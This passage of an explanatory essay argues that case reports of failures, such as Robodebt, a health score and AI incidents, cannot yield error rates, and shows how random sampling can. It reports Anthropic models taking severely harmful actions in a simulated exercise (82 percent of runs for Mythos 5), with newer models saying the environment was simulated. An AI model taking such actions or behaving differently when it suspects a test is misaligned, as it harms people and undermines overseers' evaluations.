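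Anthropic found the incidents by searching old records, not through an alarm during the tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A later search covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic was examining its own products, and other AI models did much of the classifying. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently.

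### Why these cases give no error rate

Investigators hold inquiries into systems that fail, not into systems that work. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each delegate decisions to a system that has passed a stability test. Investigators might write reports on the worst four failures whether 10 of the systems have a serious fault or 300 do, so somebody who reads only the reports can't tell how common serious faults are.

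The selection also distorts the mix of errors. Suppose there are 100 faulty systems, half of which give varying answers and half of which repeat the same wrong answer. Varying answers attract complaints, so staff might quickly fix 40 of the varying systems but only 10 of the consistent ones. Of the 50 faults that last long enough to cause a scandal, 40 would then be stable, or 80 percent, up from 50 percent of the original faults. Some stable errors are never discovered, which biases the mix in the other direction. Finding the error in the health score required access to records that few researchers have.

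The numbers within each case don't provide a rate either. Robodebt's 60 percent was a projection from a pilot, not a count of checked debts. Dividing the 381,000 people who got refunds by the 866,857 discrepancies in the original plan would be meaningless, because one figure counts people and the other counts possible overpayments. The government also later extended the scheme to more years. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million records would overstate how safe the models are, because most of those records came from other kinds of work, and many gave a model no chance to reach an outside system.

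In a designed experiment, Anthropic ran a simulated exercise with no permitted solution 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates apply only to that exercise, in which an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had also said, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

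After the rocket exploded, it was obvious that the tests should have included its trajectory, but it was less obvious beforehand. The engineers had seven risky variables to consider and had reasons, some of them sound, for leaving three unprotected. Any one of these cases is enough to refute the claim that a system is safe to trust if it always gives the same answer. But a hospital can't use them to estimate how likely its own system is to be consistent but wrong.

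To estimate an error rate, an organisation has to sample ordinary decisions before it knows which ones are wrong. The Australian department could have drawn 500 of the computer's proposed debts at random and checked them against payslips before sending any letters. If 300 had been false, the estimated share of false debts among all those proposed would have been about 56 to 64 percent. The formula gave the same result every time it was run, so all the false debts would have been stable errors.
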